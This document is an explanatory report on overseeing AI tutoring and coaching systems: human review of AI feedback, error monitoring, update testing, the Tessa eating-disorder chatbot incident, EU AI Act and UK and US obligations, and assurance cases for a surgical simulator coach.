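Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that human review needs "structured checks and clear accountability mechanisms". Reviewers need to see the trainee's original work. In two of the five errors in the UK trial, LearnLM misquoted the option a pupil had chosen, once calling it "Certain" when it was "Impossible". Such a draft reads well on its own, and a tutor can catch the error only by looking at the question. Reviewers also need the task, the earlier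 conversation and the standard for a good answer. An AI-written summary is not enough, because it may repeat the AI's misreading.

Reviewers add most when they know something the AI does not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists did better when they received background information that the AI lacked, but on average did no better when they received the AI's predictions. One reason was that they treated their own judgement and the AI's as independent. Similarly, if a pupil's 7 looks like a 1 and the AI and the teacher both misread it, the teacher may take the AI's reading as confirmation, even though both relied on the same unclear digit. The radiologists were using a decision aid, but a teacher who reviews an AI coach's comments could make the same mistake.

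Reviewers could also mark work before they see the AI's mark, so that it cannot influence theirs. This takes longer, but a course could do it for a random sample.

A course can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the drafts they check. Suppose a tutor catches 35 of 50 planted errors and so misses 30%. If 2% of the AI's own drafts are wrong and their errors are equally hard to spot, about 0.6% of the messages that trainees receive will still be wrong. The software must hold back every planted draft, even if the tutor approves it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the researchers behind the Greek experiment are developing training that shows teachers how and when their judgement is likely to fail. A course could use planted errors to test whether such training helps.

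### Why complaints undercount errors

Once a coach is in use, the easiest errors to count are those that trainees report. Suppose 200 of a coach's 10,000 answers are wrong. If trainees report 15% of them, as in the experiment with the statistics chatbot, the course receives 30 reports and the error rate appears to be 0.3% instead of 2%. That experiment paid people a small bonus for reporting errors, so without a bonus, trainees may report even fewer.

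Complaints can also mislead instructors about which errors the coach makes. Suppose the 200 errors are 100 false rejections of correct work and 100 false acceptances of mistakes, and trainees report 28 of the rejections and 2 of the acceptances. The instructor would conclude that the coach is too strict. Making it more lenient would reduce the complaints, but it would accept more mistakes.

A random review avoids both problems because it does not depend on anyone noticing the error. If experts read 500 of the 10,000 answers, they should find about 10 errors. That gives an estimated error rate of 2%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 3.7%, or roughly 100 to 370 wrong answers in all. At a minute per answer, the review would take just over eight hours. The range assumes that the errors are independent and that the experts miss none.

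A monthly review of 500 answers is better for roughly estimating the error rate than for detecting a change in it. If the rate doubled from 2% to 4% between two reviews, there would be only about a 46% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, experts would have to read about 1,140 answers each month.

Complaints remain useful for finding particular faults, especially dangerous ones that a random sample could easily miss. Staff should act immediately on even one credible report of dangerous advice, whatever the average error rate. They should also search the coach's other answers for the same fault, since a systematic error has probably reached trainees who did not complain.

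### Test scores as a warning sign

Monitoring should also include tests that trainees take without the coach, since falling scores can reveal a loss of learning even when reviewers find few errors. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds school trials, plans to measure this in 2027. The foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes one trial that will test pupils without AI one to two weeks after they revise with it, and another that will test what they retain after about three weeks. A course could test its trainees after similar intervals.

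Instructors can often learn more from trainees' wrong answers than from the average score. Suppose 9 of 300 statistics students confused ordinal and nominal variables last year, and 45 of 300 do so this year, after the course introduced a coach. The average mark might hardly change, but the instructor would have good reason to search the coach's comments for that confusion. The coach may not be the cause, because this year's students or teaching may also differ. Tests also reveal a mistake only after trainees have learned it, so they cannot replace a review of the coach's answers.

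### Updates and the case of Tessa

A test result applies only to the version tested. The UK trial used a version of LearnLM built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but by the time the results came out, Google had merged LearnLM's teaching abilities into newer Gemini models and recommended one of those instead. A school that adopted the newer model could not assume that tutors would still approve 74% of its drafts.

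The chatbot Tessa shows how badly an unchecked change can turn out. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered it to people seeking help with eating and body image. Tessa was not an AI coach in the sense used here, because its users were not training for anything, but a coach can change in the same way.

The version of Tessa that researchers had studied could give only a limited number of prewritten replies (WYSU, 2023). In 2022, Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, added a feature that used generative AI to write new ones. Cass's chief executive told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the change (Michigan Public, 2023). NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

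In May 2023, the activist Sharon Maxwell posted on Instagram that NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, had given her harmful advice. Tessa told people to eat 1,000 fewer calories a day and to measure their body fat with calipers, according to AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice*. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse, though it might pass as ordinary diet advice elsewhere. NEDA took Tessa offline within about two days of learning of the problem. Less than a week earlier, the charity had announced plans to replace its human helpline staff with the chatbot (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*).

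The earlier research did not show that the new version was safe, because the researchers had tested only the old replies. Responsibility was also divided. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, the researcher Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft designed the content and Cass operated the chatbot. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to announce every change and wait for the customer's approval.

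Before approving an update, course staff can run the old and new versions on the same saved cases, including past errors and requests that the coach must refuse. They should compare individual answers as well as the total number of errors. Suppose each version fails 12 of 400 cases, so the error rate stays at 3%. If only four of the failures are the same, the update has introduced eight new ones. Staff should run this check when the coach's instructions or course materials change, as well as when the model changes. They can then release the new version to a small group first, with a teacher approving its messages.

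### Records, withdrawal and correction

After a serious error, staff need to find out who received the wrong advice. Gizmodo reported that outsiders could not tell how many of Tessa's 2,500 users had received harmful replies. A course should keep each answer with the trainee's question, the date and the version of the coach. For each incident, it should record how serious the error was, how staff discovered it, and what they did about it. These records help the course's trainees whether or not the law requires a report. Because they contain trainees' work and mistakes, the course should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

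Staff should decide in advance what would make them withdraw the coach and who has the authority to do it. A dangerous answer may justify switching off the whole system immediately, while a repeated error about one formula may justify blocking only that topic. The course also needs a replacement, such as a teacher or the coach's previous version. Withdrawal is harder for an organisation that has given up the human service the AI replaced.

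Switching off the coach does not correct what trainees have already learned from it. NEDA announced that its chatbot Tessa "may have given information that was harmful", according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. A general notice like this does not identify which advice users should disregard. Trainees who received a wrong comment need the same specific correction and later check as participants in a pilot with seeded errors.

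Students whose correct work the coach rejected need a message too, because they may have abandoned a sound method. The instructor should also revise any marks the error affected and tell the whole class the correct rule, since students share feedback.

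## What do laws and standards require, and how is the case for deployment made?

A course can adopt most of these safeguards voluntarily. The law requires some of them, but mainly for AI systems that grade people, and much less for those that only coach.

### Which coaches fall under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for the uses it lists as "high-risk". Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list as amended in July 2026. In education and vocational training, the list covers AI systems that decide on admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating in tests.

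An AI coach arguably evaluates learning outcomes whenever it judges a trainee's answer. The list includes such evaluation "when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". Read literally, this would cover almost any tutor that chooses the next exercise based on the last answer.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a narrower view, classing a system that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk only if its evaluation counts towards a final result. They separate summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps a student improve.

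| AI system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Grader whose marks count towards a final grade | Yes |
| Learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports help teachers decide grades | Yes |
| System that assesses which level of course a student should take next | Yes |
| Tutor that gives feedback and adjusts the difficulty of exercises | No |
| Pronunciation tool whose feedback only the learner uses | No |
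| Language app that students choose themselves and that leads to no recognised certificate | No |

An AI coach can therefore become high-risk without any change to its software if a teacher starts using its reports for grades and the developer intended that use. A grading system is not exempt just because a teacher approves its marks.

Adjusting difficulty can be hard to distinguish from choosing a level. The draft treats a system as high-risk if it determines the most suitable "training module" for a student to follow next, but not if it makes the next exercises easier. In the simulation by Kamalov and colleagues, a tutor that wrongly rejected correct answers kept setting easier work, which could hold a pupil back as much as a wrong placement would. The draft would probably not classify that tutor as high-risk.

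The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Even final guidelines would not bind the courts, which could give more weight to the words about steering.

AI coaches used at work may fall under a separate entry, for AI systems that monitor and evaluate employees' performance. A sales coach that scores calls for a manager fits this description, but it is less clear whether one does if only the sales agent sees the feedback. A surgical resident is both a trainee and an employee, so a hospital may have to check both entries.

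Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI coaches and other AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI tutor that scans pupils' faces for signs of boredom would probably break this rule.

AI can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A CPR device that used AI to judge compressions might qualify, because a wrong signal could endanger a patient. The 2026 amendments exclude AI that only assists users or optimizes performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

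### Duties and dates

The Act sets no maximum error rate, even for high-risk systems. It requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*. The developer must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that was measured. A school should ask for separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

The organisation that uses a high-risk system has duties too. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. A list of job titles does not prove this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they can decide, what should make them step in and whom they then contact.

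The organisation must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, as the European Commission's *Article 26* explains. Six months may be too short for a course. If a coach teaches a false rule in October and the mistake is discovered in a June exam, the records of what it told each student may already be gone.

If using the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, the organisation must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. The Act defines these as events such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights. If a grader applied a wrong definition to 300 students' work, the error would probably not count as a serious incident unless the marks led to a worse harm, such as discrimination.

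These duties do not apply yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that amended the Act, postponed them from August 2026:

- **2 December 2027:** the duties start for the listed high-risk uses, including those in education and employment.
- **2 August 2028:** they start for AI in regulated products.
- **2 August 2030:** older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply.

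Other high-risk systems already in use when the duties start must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A grader on sale before December 2027 could therefore be exempt from the duties for years. Replacing its language model might count as a significant change, but the amending law does not settle this.

One reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. A developer that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the matching legal duty. By October 2026 only one such standard existed, on how AI companies manage quality, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Developers still have no official standard for what accuracy is "appropriate" in a grader.

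Lighter duties apply to coaches outside the high-risk group. Organisations that supply or use any AI system must support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amended law requires no particular level. Developers must also make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious, but neither duty requires anyone to show students which answers are wrong.

### Standards in the UK and the United States

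The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, updated in January 2026, deal with coaching much more directly. They apply to products for schools and colleges in England. By default, a product should not give final answers or full solutions. It should start with hints, ask learners to try the problem themselves, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them.

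These rules mostly address help that is correct but replaces pupils' own thinking. The standards are less specific about wrong advice and set no limit on errors. Products should "consistently perform as intended", avoid flattery and unjustified confidence, and keep a record of pupils' questions and the replies. Developers should test each new version before release and provide a way to complain.

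Developers should also publish a child-development plan that includes "outcome measures and review intervals". The measures could include a retention test taken without the coach, but the standards do not require one. A survey or a count of completed exercises could also meet the standards.

The standards are guidance, although a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Schools* describes them as safeguards that developers "must meet". They refer to some laws that are binding, such as those on data protection and equality. A school can make the standards themselves binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract.

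In the United States, the main federal guidance for schools on AI concerns spending. In a July 2025 letter, the Department of Education told schools and states that they could use federal grants for AI tutoring and teaching materials if they followed existing law. The Department listed principles such as keeping educators in charge, protecting data and making tools accessible. In the letter, it did not set an error limit or ask for tests of what pupils have learned, taken without the AI. Federal laws on pupil privacy and discrimination apply to schools whether or not they use AI.

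The International Coaching Federation, which accredits human coaches, has a voluntary framework for AI coaching. It adapts the skills the federation expects of human coaches and adds standards for testing, privacy and security. The federation's members mostly help clients pursue their own career or personal goals, where advice can seldom be checked against a correct answer, so the framework is a better guide to how a coaching conversation should go than to how accurate a statistics tutor should be.

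### Flight training

Aviation's strict training rules are written for human teachers. EU pilot-licensing rules generally require anyone who gives flight or simulator instruction to hold an instructor certificate. An AI coach cannot hold this certificate, but it can support an instructor who does.

The AI Act reaches aviation partly through the EU's separate aviation law. When the Commission writes detailed aviation rules, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The 2026 amendments extend this duty to further parts of the aviation law, including its article on aircrew training. The duty applies to the Commission's future rules and does not specify how a flight school should test an AI coach today.

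The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* covers AI in aviation generally and does not set rules for AI instruction, but two of its principles are useful for AI coaches. It warns against treating AI as a person, because people must remain responsible. It also separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, because a test before release is weaker evidence about a system that keeps changing.

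### From claim to evidence

Because the rules don't define "appropriate" accuracy, a training organisation must decide for itself whether a coach is good enough. An assurance case sets out that decision in writing. It starts with a claim, such as "this coach does not teach residents to press too hard", and ends with evidence, such as a test in which surgeons and the coach judged the same recordings. The argument in between explains why the evidence supports the claim.

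The argument is often the weakest part of the case for deployment. Even if the coach agrees with surgeons on old recordings, someone still has to explain why it would do as well with new residents and why correct prompts would help them learn.

Engineers at the University of York developed a method for the machine-learning part of such a case, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins and colleagues published it in 2021. It has six stages, shown here for a coach that warns surgical residents about excessive force on a simulator:

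1. **Scope.** The team describes what the model does within the whole system and which hazards it could contribute to. Here, the model might miss dangerous force.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns each hazard into something it can test, such as detecting dangerous force within one second.
3. **Data.** It shows that the training and test recordings are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They should include left-handed residents, for example.
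4. **Learning.** It explains how it built the model and why it chose that design.
5. **Verification.** It tests the model on recordings that the developers have not used or seen.
6. **Deployment.** It shows that the model still works inside the real simulator, and that the system can detect problems such as a faulty force sensor.

At each stage, the team writes down the evidence and the argument that connects it to the requirement. AMLAS covers only the model, so a coach could pass all six stages and still teach badly. The rest of the case has to cover the choice of goals, the wording of the prompts and what residents can do afterwards. The method suits a force classifier better than a chatbot, because the classifier's correct outputs are much easier to list in advance.

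### A short case for a simulator coach

Suppose a hospital wants to use this coach with second-year neurosurgical residents who practise removing a simulated brain tumour. It would not use the coach in exams, for other procedures or in real operations. The claim is that residents who practise with the coach will be at least as safe in their first supervised operations as residents taught by an instructor alone.

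The hospital lists what could go wrong and sets a limit for each hazard before it sees any results. All figures below are invented.

| Hazard | Severity | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coach misses force that would injure healthy tissue | Dangerous | 1 in 1,000 such moments | No misses in 3,000 moments |
| Residents learn to work too cautiously and leave tumour behind | Serious | 4 percentage points more tumour left than with an instructor alone | 2 points more (95% range: 1 less to 5 more) |
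| The coach corrects a safe movement | Moderate | 2% of prompts | 4 of 500 prompts |
| The coach repeats a prompt that the resident has already followed | Minor | 10% of prompts | 30 of 500 prompts |

The coach meets the limits for the moderate and minor hazards, even after allowing for chance. The other two results look good but leave serious doubts.

The result for dangerous force would be just enough to support the limit if the 3,000 moments were independent, but they came from only 60 residents. If the coach fails with everyone who holds the instruments in an unusual way, it could be unreliable for up to about 5% of residents.

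The tumour result comes from an unaided test after practice. The best estimate of the loss is within the limit, but the range extends to 5 points, so the hospital has not ruled out an unacceptable loss.

The evidence therefore does not support the original claim. It may support a narrower one, that the coach is acceptable as an addition to an instructor if three conditions are met. The instructor must review the force recording after every session without relying on the coach's verdict. Each resident must pass an unaided test, which includes the amount of tumour left, before operating on a patient. The hospital must keep collecting results, especially from residents whose technique was rare in the first group.

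The case should also state when the hospital will withdraw the coach:

- An instructor confirms that the coach missed or praised dangerous force. The hospital suspends it until surgeons and the developer have found the cause.
- A later group of residents leaves over 4 points more tumour than residents taught by an instructor alone.
- The developer changes the model, or the hospital changes the simulator, and nobody has repeated the tests.
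- Instructors no longer have time to review the recordings.

The last condition matters because the narrower claim depends on the instructor. If the reviews stop, the hospital's own case no longer supports how it is using the coach, even if the software is unchanged.

### When the case is only paperwork

Assurance cases have failed badly in other fields. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

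Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that this danger is inherent in the method, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. A hospital that has already paid for a coach has an incentive to do the same. In the invented case, someone could make the claim appear to hold by raising the limit for leftover tumour from 4 points to 6 after seeing the results.

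The usual reply is that an independent reviewer should challenge the case by looking for trainees, tasks and conditions for which the claim would be false. The project team then has to answer each objection in writing. A reviewer of the hospital's case might ask how many of the 60 residents were left-handed, or whether the instructors who labelled the recordings had helped to design the coach.

A formally independent reviewer can still fail to check the work properly, as Haddon-Cave found of the independent adviser on the Nimrod project. A reviewer needs the original data, enough time and the power to delay the decision, and should start before the organisation signs a contract. It also helps to set the limits in advance and give the reviewer a dated copy, so that nobody can change them unnoticed.

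A small school doesn't have the resources to do this for every AI coach. It could ask a teacher from another department to spend an afternoon trying to make the coach fail, and reserve the full process for coaches whose errors could injure someone or affect a qualification.

### Who is responsible for what

For high-risk systems, the AI Act divides the main duties between the developer and the organisation that uses the system. The table below extends that division, as good practice, to instructors and to AI coaches that are not high-risk.

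| | Before use | During use | After a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests the coach and states its error rates and limits | Watches for faults and announces changes | Finds the cause and warns other customers |
| Training organisation | Checks that the evidence fits its own trainees and decides whether to use the coach | Gives instructors time and authority, and keeps records | Suspends the coach and contacts affected trainees |
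| Instructor | Learns where the coach tends to fail | Reviews its work and overrules it when necessary | Reports the error and reteaches the point |

Often one company makes the language model and another builds the coach on it. Under the UK standards, the company that deals with the school is responsible for assurance, even where the model's maker has to do the work. This gives the school a single supplier to hold to account, but that supplier may not be able to inspect the model or prevent changes to it.

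A school can also take on a developer's duties, because under the AI Act an organisation that turns a general chatbot into an exam grader can become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker normally has to help by providing information, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points to an exception for a maker that has expressly ruled out high-risk uses. A teacher who pastes exam scripts into a chatbot to grade them may therefore create duties that the school does not know about and cannot easily meet.

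It is fair to hold an instructor responsible for missing an error only if they could realistically have caught it, though organisations may be tempted to pass responsibility to the instructor as the last person able to catch it. In the UK tutoring simulation, a tutor would have had about 11 seconds per draft. If a mistake gets through at that pace, the organisation that set the workload is more responsible than the tutor who missed it.
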